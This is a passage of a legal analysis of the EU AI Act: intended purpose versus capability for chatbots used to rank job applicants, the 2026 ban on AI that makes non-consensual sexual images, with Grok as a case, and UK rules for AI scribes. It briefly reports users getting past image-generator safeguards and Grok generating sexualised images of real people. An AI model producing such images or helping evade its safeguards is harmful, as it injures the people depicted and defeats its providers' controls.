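The final Act, published in July 2024, drew on both positions. Duties on AI *systems* still depend mainly on purpose, as Hacker and his colleagues preferred, while a new chapter imposes duties on general-purpose AI *models* because of their capabilities. The Act dropped the Council's rule for systems that might be put to high-risk use, along with the good-faith exemption.

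### What the providers of models must do

Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation, give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate the models, reduce EU-wide risks from them, report serious incidents, and protect them against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

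A provider can't escape these duties by describing a model narrowly. The model's purpose appears only in the documentation, which must list the tasks the model is meant to perform and the provider's acceptable use policy. The chapter on models has applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission had not requested any technical standards for models by October 2026 and pointed companies to a code of practice instead. Following the code does not give a company the legal presumption of compliance that following an official standard would.

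The duties on providers of general-purpose models do little to protect job applicants. A provider could document its model thoroughly and test whether it helps people build weapons without checking whether it ranks women below equally qualified men. The high-risk rules do require such checks, but they apply to AI systems rather than to models.

### How a system becomes high-risk

Article 6 of the Act contains two routes into the high-risk class. The first, through product law, covers an AI system that is a safety component of a product covered by the laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product, if an independent body must assess the product. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A component now has a safety function if its *intended purpose* is to prevent or reduce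 risks to people or property. But a component whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts, whatever its maker intended, so even this route depends on effect as well as purpose.

The other route matters more for chatbots. Annex III lists particular uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential services and benefits
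- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

Only the uses listed within an area count, and the Commission can change the list only through a formal procedure. In employment, point 4(a) covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates.

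A system that falls under Annex III can still avoid the high-risk class through an exemption in Article 6(3). The system must only perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepare for an assessment, and it must not materially influence the decision. The exemption never covers profiling, the automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics. A provider who relies on the exemption must document the reasoning before the system goes on sale and register the system in an EU database.

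The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, give examples of where these lines fall. A tool that only writes a job description from tasks and qualifications a recruiter has already chosen performs a narrow procedural task and is exempt. A similar tool that also works out the necessary qualifications, or compares applicants' CVs with the description it wrote, is high-risk. A general chatbot can do all of this in one conversation, so the distinction helps makers of recruitment software but is of little use to chatbot makers.

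Human review does not take a system out of Annex III. The Commission reasons that a person's involvement cannot change the provider's intended purpose for the system. It can only help show that the system's task is minor enough for the filter.

### Who answers for a changed purpose

Under Article 25(1)(c), a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider if it modifies the intended purpose of a system that has not been classified as high-risk and the system becomes high-risk as a result. The text expressly includes general-purpose AI systems, which closes the gap in the 2021 proposal.

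The new provider must manage risks, check the quality of the data, write technical documentation, arrange human oversight, and make sure the system is accurate and robust. It must also carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Providers of recruitment systems perform this check themselves, because only some biometric systems in Annex III need an outside body to do it. Even so, an employer that has only subscribed to a chatbot would struggle to document training data it has never seen.

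Under Article 25(2), once a third party becomes the provider, the original provider no longer counts as the provider of that specific system but must cooperate closely with the new one. The 2026 amendment specifies that this cooperation includes, where relevant, technical documentation sufficient for assessing compliance, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and targeted technical access for testing.

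Under the exception at the end of Article 25(2), an original provider that has "clearly specified" that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one has no duty to cooperate or hand over documents. The legislators probably meant to remove only those duties, although the exception, read literally, removes the whole paragraph, including the sentence that releases the original provider from its role. The literal reading would penalise companies for forbidding the conversion, and the closing words mention only cooperation and documentation.

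The exception gives providers a strong reason to forbid high-risk uses. It also leaves a customer who ignores the prohibition with all the duties of a provider and no right to the information needed to fulfil them. An employer that wants to comply would have to find another supplier. That may be the intended effect, but only employers who know about the rule will respond to it.

The exception also leaves several questions open, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), an issue paper for the think tank CERRE. The paper belongs to a series that had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft. The exception does not settle where a provider must state the restriction or whether technical safeguards must back it up. The neighbouring Article 25(4) requires suppliers of AI systems, models or components for a high-risk system to agree in writing with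 its provider on the help they will give. It contains no matching exception, so a company that has forbidden high-risk conversion might still owe help when a customer builds its chatbot into a recruitment product.

The Act also does not appear to require anyone who changes a system's purpose to tell the original provider. Schnurr adds that a company may find it difficult or impossible to monitor what all its customers do when it sells access to a general system through an API, an interface that lets other software use the system.

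### The Commission's reading of a broad description

Article 25(1)(c) applies only if the original system was not high-risk. In paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines, the European Commission questions whether this is true of many general chatbots.

Under the paragraph, the Commission first considers everything the provider has published or agreed about the system: instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, advertising and technical documentation. If these present the system as suitable for many kinds of task and setting, and the provider has not ruled out high-risk uses throughout, the Commission will treat those uses as part of its intended purpose, making the system high-risk from the start. This applies "in particular" where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do.

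Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service will not help a provider whose presentation, examples or positioning promote those uses. Any limits must be "clearly, concretely, and coherently described across all materials". The law firm DLA Piper's note *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) says this is in effect a presumption against broadly marketed systems, and that many providers expressly advertise uses in recruitment, legal research and public decision-making.

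A general description therefore counts against a chatbot company under paragraph 12, although it helps the company under medical device law. The company must say what the system is *not* for.

A chatbot whose purpose includes every use in Annex III would have to meet the high-risk requirements for ranking applicants, scoring borrowers, assessing asylum claims and much else. Hacker and his colleagues thought in 2023 that this would be close to impossible. Most companies would instead rule out the high-risk uses in all their materials, and Bertuzzi reported that some had begun to do so by 2025. Paragraph 12 is therefore likely to lead providers to forbid more uses and advertise more cautiously, and few chatbots are likely to be assessed for recruitment.

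### Objections to paragraph 12

BSA, a software industry trade association, wants the Commission to change its draft guidelines. In *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act’s Risk-Based Approach* (2026), it argues that paragraph 12 turns a test of intended purpose into a test of capability. BSA says that general-purpose systems can by nature serve many purposes, and that no provider can technically block every foreseeable high-risk use. If foreseeability is enough, it reasons, every general-purpose system becomes high-risk, and the distinction between the two categories disappears. BSA adds that Article 25 already makes the company that changes a system's purpose responsible, and that splitting responsibility with the original provider would cause confusion.

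BSA overstates what the draft requires. The Commission asks providers to exclude high-risk uses consistently in their materials, not to make those uses technically impossible. Elsewhere in the draft, it rejects classifying systems by capability alone, explaining that a system for evaluating tenders does not become a recruitment system merely because it could in theory assess an offer from a self-employed person. BSA's remedy is also odd, because even if the Commission deleted the sentence about feasible and foreseeable uses, as BSA asks, the sentence before it would still make a broadly presented system high-risk if its provider had not excluded such uses.

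A stronger objection rests on Article 3, which defines intended purpose as what the provider has specified and defines foreseeable misuse separately. If a provider never mentions recruitment, it is a stretch to say it has *specified* recruitment, and treating recruitment as an intended purpose because it is foreseeable confuses the two definitions. The law firm PLMJ likewise concludes that the Commission's reading blurs the line between them.

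The Act's history also gives opponents a fair argument that the Commission is using non-binding guidance to bring back a rule that the legislators dropped. Paragraph 12 resembles the Council's 2022 text, which gave general-purpose systems high-risk duties unless their providers credibly excluded high-risk uses. The legislators left that rule out of the final Act. They can write a test of capability and safeguards when they want one, as they did in July 2026 in the ban on AI systems that make sexual images without consent.

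The Commission's best answer begins with the definition of intended purpose, which covers advertising and sales statements as well as instructions. A company that sells an assistant "for any task at work" has described its purpose, and an ordinary buyer in a personnel department would take "any task" to include sorting job applications. The company chose those words because they attract more customers than a narrower description would. It seems fair to hold the company to them, especially when it can avoid this by clearly excluding such uses and keeping its advertisements consistent with the exclusion.

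The text of the Act also offers some support. Article 25(1)(c) refers to general-purpose AI systems that have not been classified as high-risk, which would be a strange phrase if none could be. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave authorities a procedure for general-purpose systems that deployers can use directly for at least one high-risk purpose and that may not meet the Act's requirements. Without something like paragraph 12, a provider would have fewer duties the more vaguely it described its system.

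On balance, the Commission's reading is convincing where a company advertises a system as suitable for everything. It is weaker where the company has said little, because the reading then depends mostly on which uses were foreseeable.

The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT Europe), a digital rights group, worries mainly that the Commission's draft guidance leaves too many systems out of the high-risk class. According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*, the group argues that some of the draft's examples wrongly suggest that human oversight can remove a system from that class. It warns of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output even when the decision is formally theirs. The Commission's general principle on human oversight already matches CDT Europe's position, so the dispute is about whether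 the examples follow that principle.

CDT Europe also wants wider coverage in education, welfare, migration and biometrics. In education, it would include systems that assess pupils during a course to guide their learning, as well as those that mark final exams. On general-purpose AI, it points out that a model may become high-risk in use even though its provider never intended this, and asks the Commission to specify when a deployer who changes the purpose becomes the provider. BSA and CDT Europe both want the customer's responsibility defined more clearly, but BSA wants to relieve the original provider, while CDT Europe wants to make sure that somebody is responsible.

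The consultation closed on 23 July 2026. By early December, neither the final guidelines nor the separate guidelines on Article 25 that the Commission has said it is preparing seemed to have been published. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### A chatbot that ranks job applicants

Suppose a furniture chain receives 400 applications for twelve sales jobs. A recruiter uploads the CVs to a general chatbot the chain subscribes to and asks it to rank the thirty best candidates. She reads those thirty CVs before choosing whom to interview, and nobody reads the other 370.

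The use itself is easy to classify as high-risk. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission puts tools that score or rank applicants in this category even when recruiters can override the result, because the ranking is a primary input to the decision. The system is therefore high-risk even though the recruiter reads the top thirty applications. The filter in Article 6(3) would not exempt it either, since the ranking materially influences who gets an interview, and scoring people from their CVs is very likely profiling. Who counts as the provider of this high-risk system is uncertain and depends on what the chatbot company has told its customers.

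**The company's materials don't mention recruitment.** They advertise "an assistant for every kind of work" and exclude no high-risk uses. Under paragraph 12, the chatbot's intended purpose includes ranking applicants, so the chatbot company is the provider of a high-risk system and should have assessed it before putting it on the market. The furniture chain is a deployer. It has not modified the intended purpose, which already included ranking.

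By contrast, DLA Piper says that, in general, the user of a general-purpose system determines its specific use and so defines the intended purpose "in the regulatory sense". That is hard to reconcile with Article 3, which refers to the use intended *by the provider*. But DLA Piper's position would probably describe the result if the Commission abandons paragraph 12 or a court rejects it. The chatbot's original purpose would then not include recruitment, and the chain could become the provider under Article 25(1)(c).

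**The terms exclude recruitment, but the marketing shows it.** The usage policy forbids ranking applicants, but a video on the company's website shows a personnel manager using the product to rank them. The Commission's answer is clearest in this case. The exclusion fails because the company promotes the use it forbids, so the chatbot company is again the provider and the furniture chain a deployer. The chain may have broken its contract, but that does not change the classification. Less obvious cases will depend on how much promotion is enough. A salesperson's careless remark is a sales statement, but it would hardly amount to the "overall presentation" of a product with millions of users.

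Because the company's terms, help pages and advertisements all clearly exclude evaluating job applicants, the chatbot is not high-risk on account of recruitment, and the company is not the provider of a recruitment system. The furniture chain uses the chatbot to evaluate applicants anyway. Whether the chain becomes the provider depends on whether the recruiter's prompt "modified the intended purpose".

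A prompt can change the intended purpose of a general-purpose AI system, at least when a company turns the prompt into a tool. Schnurr considers a firm that connects to a general system through an API, sends it a job description and a batch of CVs with a carefully written prompt template, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. In his analysis, that firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Article 25(1)(c) requires only a change of purpose, so it doesn't matter that the firm has not technically altered the model or the chatbot.

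He finds the answer less clear when a company gives all its employees a general assistant and the personnel department starts using it. In his example, the recruiters still rank the candidates themselves but use the assistant to summarise CVs and perhaps to compare candidates' skills and degrees. The furniture chain's recruiter falls between the two cases because she has built no tool but leaves the ranking to the AI.

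There is a reasonable argument that her prompt does not modify the chatbot's intended purpose. That purpose is the one the chatbot company specified in its materials, which she has not changed. She has used the chatbot against its instructions, which counts as misuse under the Act if it is foreseeable. If every such use also modified the purpose, a deployer could hardly misuse a system in a high-risk area without becoming its provider, and a single question would require a conformity assessment. Schnurr warns that a low threshold could turn many deployers into providers, contrary to the Act's aim of proportionate rules.

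The opposite argument is that a ranking affects applicants in the same way whether it comes from a saved template or from a sentence typed into a chat window. If only purpose-built tools counted, an employer could avoid the high-risk rules by telling its recruiters to retype the request each time. If the chain does not become the provider, the system that rejected 370 people has no provider, because the chatbot company has excluded the use and the chain is only the deployer of a low-risk product. The applicants would then have to rely on data protection and discrimination law.

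A workable test would be whether the employer has adopted the use as its own. If managers approve it, instruct recruiters to do it, or let it become the normal way of shortlisting, then on any sensible reading the employer has given the system a new purpose, with or without a template. One recruiter's experiment against company rules looks more like misuse. This test fits the wording of Article 25 reasonably well, but no court or authority has endorsed it, and it doesn't settle the wide range of cases in which staff drift into a habit that nobody decided on. Schnurr asks the Commission to address such drift in its guidance.

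Part of the difficulty is that a general chatbot outside the high-risk class has never had a conformity assessment, so an authority can compare a new use only with the provider's own description. When a retailer adapts certified recruitment software to evaluate its existing staff for promotion, the authority can compare that use with the purpose in the software's original assessment.

AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, make the question even harder. The furniture chain might ask an agent to "fill the twelve vacancies" and leave the method open. The agent might then score and rank the applicants, though nobody prompted it to. Schnurr thinks Article 25(1)(c) is poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour. Filling vacancies is recruitment however the agent goes about it, so this request is easy to classify, but a request to "reduce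 the backlog in the personnel inbox" would be harder.

The answer also determines who enforces the rules. Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model, so it would usually supervise the maker of a leading chatbot. National authorities supervise other deployers and would normally supervise an employer that became the provider of a recruitment tool built on someone else's model.

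### When the rules apply

None of these employers or chatbot companies has high-risk duties under the Act yet. The rules for Annex III uses, including recruitment, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027. They also moved the rules for AI in products covered by Annex I to 2 August 2028. They attributed the delays to late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management.

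Systems already on the market get further relief. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant cut-off date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption suits machines that stay the same for years, but a chatbot company that replaces the underlying model every few months may lose it quickly if authorities regard a new model as a significant change in design.

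## The EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images without consent

The regulation that postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026 also added a ban to the AI Act. Since 2 December 2026, the ban has applied to AI systems that make realistic sexual images of real people without their consent, and to systems that make child sexual abuse material. "Nudification" apps exist only to undress people in photographs. A general image generator may be able to do the same, though its provider can truthfully say that it is meant for something else. The legislators therefore needed a rule that did not depend entirely on what the provider said the system was for.

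### The Grok images

On 29 December 2025 the social network X offered a feature for altering photos of real people with Grok, its built-in chatbot. People used it to undress others or put them in bikinis and sexual poses. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January, according to the news aggregator Newswav.

The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41 per cent of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualised images of women. Its count covered nine days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok had made. With the help of AI, it classified 12,995 of them as sexualised, and it scaled this up to about three million.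 The two estimates are closer than these totals suggest, because the Center covered eleven days and also counted men and children. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that the Center's estimate was almost two million for women and almost 25,000 for children.

Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations. On 26 January the European Commission opened its own under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. It concerned whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

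The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act contained no ban on such systems. The Council and the European Parliament each added one to their negotiating positions in March 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The final text defines the ban's conditions in more detail than either position did.

### What the ban covers

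Article 5(1)(ba) forbids placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that generates or manipulates, without an identifiable person's consent, realistic images, video, audio or similar material of that person's intimate parts or of that person in sexually explicit activity. Recital 12, in the explanatory preamble, says that realism depends on how the person's face, voice or body is depicted, even if the setting is implausible. A realistic nude image of an identifiable person standing on the moon would count, but a cartoon would not.

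The consent must be explicit, informed, freely given and specific to that generation or manipulation. A woman who posts a beach photo has not agreed to have a nude made from it. Under paragraph 1b, an edit does not count as manipulation if it neither exposes more of the body nor changes the nature of a sexual act. Examples include brightening an existing nude photograph or adding a heading to it.

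Recital 12 also excludes realistic, partly nude pictures that show no intimate parts or sexual activity. This is useful for virtual fitting rooms, but it probably also puts many of the Grok pictures outside point (ba), including those that only put women in bikinis. The published estimates counted "sexualised" images, a wider category, so they do not show how much of the Grok episode the ban would have covered.

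Article 5(1)(bb) covers child sexual abuse material, as defined in a 2011 directive. It applies regardless of consent, even if the material is wholly synthetic. The exception is for people who have a "without right" defence under national law. Recital 13 gives as examples authorities investigating crime and testers checking whether a system complies with the ban. *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) adds that member states may allow the defence for medical or scientific purposes.

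### Two triggers for providers, one for deployers

On their own, these two points could outlaw any image generator able to produce such material. Article 5(1a) narrows them by listing two situations in which a provider breaks the rule when it places a system on the market or puts it into service.

The ban applies to a system in either of two cases. In the first, the system's intended purpose is to make the forbidden material. In the second, two conditions must both be met. First, the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions make the forbidden output a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. Second, the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that output, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

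Radel-Cormann's summary presents missing safeguards as a separate ground for the ban, but the regulation joins the two conditions with "and", so both must be met. If missing safeguards were enough, the maker of a weather-map generator would need a nudity filter. The regulation also requires the result to be "reproducible", which protects a provider whose system produces a single result that nobody can obtain again.

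A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. An advertising agency may use an image generator with weak safeguards to make lawful pictures, and it does not break the rule if the generator produces a nude by accident. It does break the rule if it works around a lawful product's safeguards to make one.

This part of the ban probably doesn't cover most individual abusers, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes private, non-professional use. A man who uses AI at home to turn a colleague's photo into a nude image may still commit a crime under national law, and recital 15 allows him to be prosecuted.

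### What makes safeguards adequate

Recital 12 lists safeguards that act at different stages. A provider can remove material from the training data, train the model to refuse, check requests before the model answers them, and check pictures before users see them. It can also restrict uses, look for abusive accounts and respond to complaints.

Usage restrictions are among the listed safeguards, but safeguards are adequate only if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden output. A provider cannot show this with a sentence in its terms of service alone. It also cannot defend a weak filter just by saying that its competitors' filters are equally weak, because it must show that its own works.

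The recital is slightly more lenient than the article. Article 5(1a) requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output, while under the recital, it is enough to reduce its likelihood sufficiently. Neither sets an acceptable failure rate. If users made a million forbidden requests a month and the safeguards stopped 99.9 per cent of them, a thousand images would still get through, and an authority would have to decide whether the safeguards were reliable. The recital's wording suggests that some failures are tolerable, but a court would give more weight to the article.

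Providers must also plan for users who try to get around the safeguards without significant technical modification. When someone reports a successful method, the provider must take reasonable corrective measures. A provider that runs its system through a website could, for example, track and report misuse, within the limits of privacy law. Passing tests at release is therefore not enough to keep a product lawful.

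### Models that anyone can download

A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can quickly add a filter, but a developer that has published a model for download cannot change the copies people already have. Recital 12 allows for this difference by making the duty to correct misuse depend on how the provider released the system, with open-source releases as an example.

That allowance concerns correction after release. Safeguards before release must still be adequate, though what is reasonable depends on the system. For a downloadable product, cleaning the training data may protect people better than a separate filter, because users can remove the filter. The recital does not specify whether removing a filter counts as a "significant technical modification". If users can do it by changing a single setting, the developer would struggle to argue that it does.

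Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, explains that someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its protections, is responsible for the result as a new system. That moves responsibility to the person who made the product dangerous, if authorities can find them. Köver also reports that AlgorithmWatch, a digital rights group, opposes holding open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse by others, because this would paralyse free research and leave the market to the few large companies that already dominate it. The safeguards test avoids the worst of these effects, since a developer who takes reasonable precautions is not liable for every misuse that follows.

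A developer who publishes only a trained model could also argue that the ban does not apply, because it covers AI *systems* and the Act defines models separately. The recital mentions open-source releases, which shows that legislators expected the ban to cover some of them, but it does not specify when a downloadable model becomes a system.

### Three products under the rule

The first case is a website that turns a portrait into a nude. Köver describes some that give away the first few pictures and ask only for an email address. The site's intended purpose is to make the forbidden material, so an authority need not examine its safeguards. If the owner relabels the site as a "fashion tool", the authority can point to its advertising, or use the second trigger, because the output is foreseeable and nothing prevents it. A service for consenting adults could be lawful, but under recital 12 it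 should be able to reliably collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. A box for the user to tick saying "I have permission" would hardly meet that standard.

The second product is a general image generator with strong safeguards. It edits holiday photos and designs posters, and its model may be able to produce nudes. The provider has trained it to refuse sexual pictures of real people, checks both requests and results, suspends abusive accounts and fixes weaknesses that researchers report. This product is lawful even if a determined user occasionally gets past the safeguards. Recital 12 expressly leaves providers free to develop the technical capability. It is hard to know whether the safeguards are as strong as the provider believes. Köver notes that OpenAI and Google block requests for such images, but people can get around the blocks.

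Suppose another company sells an equally capable generator. Its usage policy forbids sexual pictures of real people, but its filter recognises only a few obvious requests. Users regularly get forbidden pictures by asking in ordinary language, and the company doesn't answer complaints. The intended purpose is innocent, but the provider still breaks the rule under the second trigger. According to Köver, the ban applies to the part of a general product that generates the forbidden content, so a company with a large chatbot could presumably comply by fixing or withdrawing its image function.

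Grok in early January 2026 looks much like this third product, at least for pictures that exposed intimate parts. Users got these pictures in large numbers with simple text requests, so the results were both foreseeable and reproducible. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year. Team size is indirect evidence, since a few engineers can run a good filter, but it is hard to imagine so small a team running a serious system for handling complaints.

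The ban did not apply in January, so the legal question is how well Grok's safeguards work now. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported a *Wired* investigation that found dozens of non-consensual sexual images still accessible on Grok's website. Public guides to getting around the restrictions were also circulating. The images may have been old, in which case they are evidence of poor removal rather than of a failure to prevent new ones. The guides are more worrying under Article 5(1a), because a provider must correct circumvention that people have observed or reported.

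### The first days of enforcement

On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission sent its first requests for information under the DSA rather than the AI Act. According to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, the Commission asked Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta whether nudification apps were available or spreading through their services and what they were doing about it. No authority appears to have announced a penalty under the ban in its first days.

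The European Commission also published draft guidelines on the ban, open for comment until 8 January 2027. They could help settle what "reliably" requires, but they will not be binding, like the Commission's other guidelines on the Act.

Writing to the app stores makes sense because many of the makers are hard to reach. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found that the sites depicted 50 members in sexual deepfakes or associated them with such material, and 46 of the 50 were women. Only eight of the 50 appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Another 22 had pages on "gateway" sites, which put a link to an AI generation tool beside a politician's biography or portrait. The researchers want the ban to cover these sites too. The ban currently covers the tool's provider,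 but a site that only links to the tool does not obviously place an AI system on the market.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A small nudification company with a turnover of €2 million would therefore face a fine of at most €140,000, and an order to withdraw its app may be a greater threat.

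National authorities will supervise most dedicated apps, but 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). The Belgian parliament had set no date for a vote on the necessary law.

The Commission's AI Office supervises AI systems built into very large platforms, including Grok on X. Under recital 32 of the amending regulation, the assessment of such a system starts with the risk reports and audits that the platform must produce under the DSA. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk, though the AI Office can still investigate for itself.

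Vergnolle asks whether the EU needed a new ban or should have enforced existing law instead. Her doubt is reasonable in Grok's case, because the DSA already required X to assess and reduce the risks of its service, and the Commission's investigation was still open when the ban began. It is less persuasive for small apps, because the DSA's strongest duties apply only to the largest platforms. Shultz and colleagues found that most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites.

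### What remains of intended purpose

Article 5(1a) can be read to mean that intended purpose failed as a test for general systems, and that legislators replaced it with a duty of care, a duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. The second trigger supports this reading. It depends on what a system can do and what its provider has done to prevent abuse, so the provider gains nothing by describing the product as a poster maker. Under the Commission's draft reading of the high-risk rules, by contrast, a provider can largely protect itself by clearly excluding certain uses in all its materials.

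The ban can also be read as keeping purpose as one of two grounds for prohibition. Purpose alone is enough to ban an app built to make these images, and it is the only test for deployers.

The safeguards trigger alone would have caught nearly every dedicated nudification app, because such apps make forbidden output easy to obtain and their providers have no reason to prevent it. The purpose trigger mainly saves authorities from having to test these apps, though it also catches any that are too unreliable to produce the same result twice. With only the purpose trigger, Grok's provider could have argued that its chatbot was for general use. Most of the ban's reach over providers therefore comes from the safeguards trigger, and the first reading is right about general-purpose systems.

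A test based on purpose works well for deployers because they choose what to make with the system. An agency that cannot retrain someone else's model can still decide not to use it to undress people in images. The legislators thus gave each party a duty that matches what it controls. They also avoided a rule based only on capability, which would have made even a well-protected generator illegal.

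### Harm that the output does not show

The safeguards trigger suits sexual images partly because software can inspect the output. But the ban depends on consent, which a picture does not show, and software may misjudge whether a face belongs to a real person. A provider can deal with this by refusing all realistic nudes of people who seem identifiable. That blocks some lawful pictures, but most users of a general image generator lose little.

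A ranking of job applicants is much harder to recognise as a problem. The output may be only a list of names with a sentence about each, and a football coach choosing volunteers or a teacher using invented CVs for a class exercise could get a similar list. Bias against women may become visible only after someone compares hundreds of results. A filter that checked each answer separately would miss it, however well it recognised offensive words.

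A provider could learn more from the input. If a customer uploads four hundred CVs and a job description and asks for a shortlist, the purpose is probably recruitment, especially if the request comes from a business account. The provider could then refuse, or send the customer to a product that has passed the checks for recruitment. But a system that looks for such patterns must examine what customers upload, including applicants' personal data, and an employer could avoid detection by submitting a few CVs at a time.

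The aims of the two rules differ as well. The EU wants nobody to make sexual images without consent, so a refusal fully achieves the rule's aim. It permits AI in recruitment if the system meets the high-risk requirements, and a chatbot that refuses to rank candidates does nothing to make rankings fairer. Legislators could still borrow part of the method by requiring providers to take reasonable steps against high-risk uses that they exclude in writing. This would work best for uses that leave clear signs in the request, the uploaded files or the pattern of account activity. It would also depend on how reliably a model keeps to a narrower task when users ask for something else.

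## Tests of keeping a language model to one task

A stated purpose carries more weight if the maker can hold the product to it. Clinics are a good place to look for evidence, because doctors increasingly use note-taking tools that run on general language models. These tools, known as AI scribes or ambient voice technology, listen to a consultation and draft the note the doctor would otherwise type. The underlying model may also be able to suggest a diagnosis, which the maker has to prevent if the scribe is meant only to write notes.

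Some makers want AI scribes to do more than draft notes. In February 2026 Epic, an American supplier of health record software, launched a tool that drafts notes and also recommends orders, according to TechTarget's *Navigating the regulatory pitfalls of AI charting*. Makers can add such a function quickly because the underlying model is already flexible enough for both jobs.

### The UK regulator's nine examples

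Under British law, a device's labelling, instructions and promotional materials determine its intended purpose. *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, which the regulator MHRA published on 29 July 2026, applies that rule to nine hypothetical AI scribes. The guidance was partly meant to clear up confusion. According to *New MHRA guidance on regulation of Ambient Voice Technology (AI Scribes)*, a note by the law firm Bristows, NHS England had in effect treated every scribe as a medical device.

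Five of the nine products are not devices. They transcribe a consultation, summarise it, sort its contents into fields, draft a letter from it, or look up clinical codes for conditions that someone named aloud, and a clinician checks the result each time. If the doctor says "asthma", the tool may offer the code for asthma. The example doesn't cover a tool that deduces a diagnosis by working out the code from a description of wheezing.

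The other four are medical devices. One suggests diagnoses for a report, and another orders follow-up tests without asking anyone. A third offers optional "insights" that can include diagnoses and treatments. Its maker says the product only summarises, and displays a warning beside the insights, but the MHRA disregards the claim and the warning because the sales material and the user interface promote the insights.

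The remaining device has the same function as the summarising scribe that is *not* a device. The only difference is that its maker claims it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". A doctor who used both products would get the same notes with the same mistakes, yet only one maker would have to meet the device rules, because the definition relies on what the maker says. Earlier that month, the EU Court of Justice had ruled, in a case about blank wristbands, that a medical claim is not enough if the product cannot perform a medical function, so an EU court might treat the scribe with the medical claim differently. The British guidance does not apply in Northern Ireland, where EU device law still governs.

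In its guidance, the MHRA calls warnings the lowest level of risk reduction and expects makers to deal with foreseeable misuse first through design, then through other protective measures. It accepts that a language model will sometimes go beyond its purpose, whether or not a user prompts it to. Misuse and unintended outputs alone do not give the product a new purpose, but the maker should design it to behave consistently with the stated one.

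Bristows points out that the MHRA has no authority over software that isn't a device, so it is unclear what happens to the maker of an ordinary scribe who leaves out these limits. The firm suggests that the MHRA might treat the omission as an implied medical claim, which would make the scribe a device, or that the maker might fail the NHS's technical standard for clinical risk and lose the right to supply NHS organisations. The second seems the more dependable sanction, because the first is hard to reconcile with the MHRA's statement that unintended outputs do not by themselves create a new purpose.

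If a scribe is a Class I device, its maker certifies it, but an independent body must assess it if it is in Class IIa or above. According to the PDF edition of the MHRA's *Guidance on Ambient Voice Technology-Enabled Products* (2026), a scribe may belong in Class IIa if it estimates the probability of a disease from the conversation and its maker intends clinicians to rely on that estimate when choosing treatment.

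### A scribe in the AI Airlock

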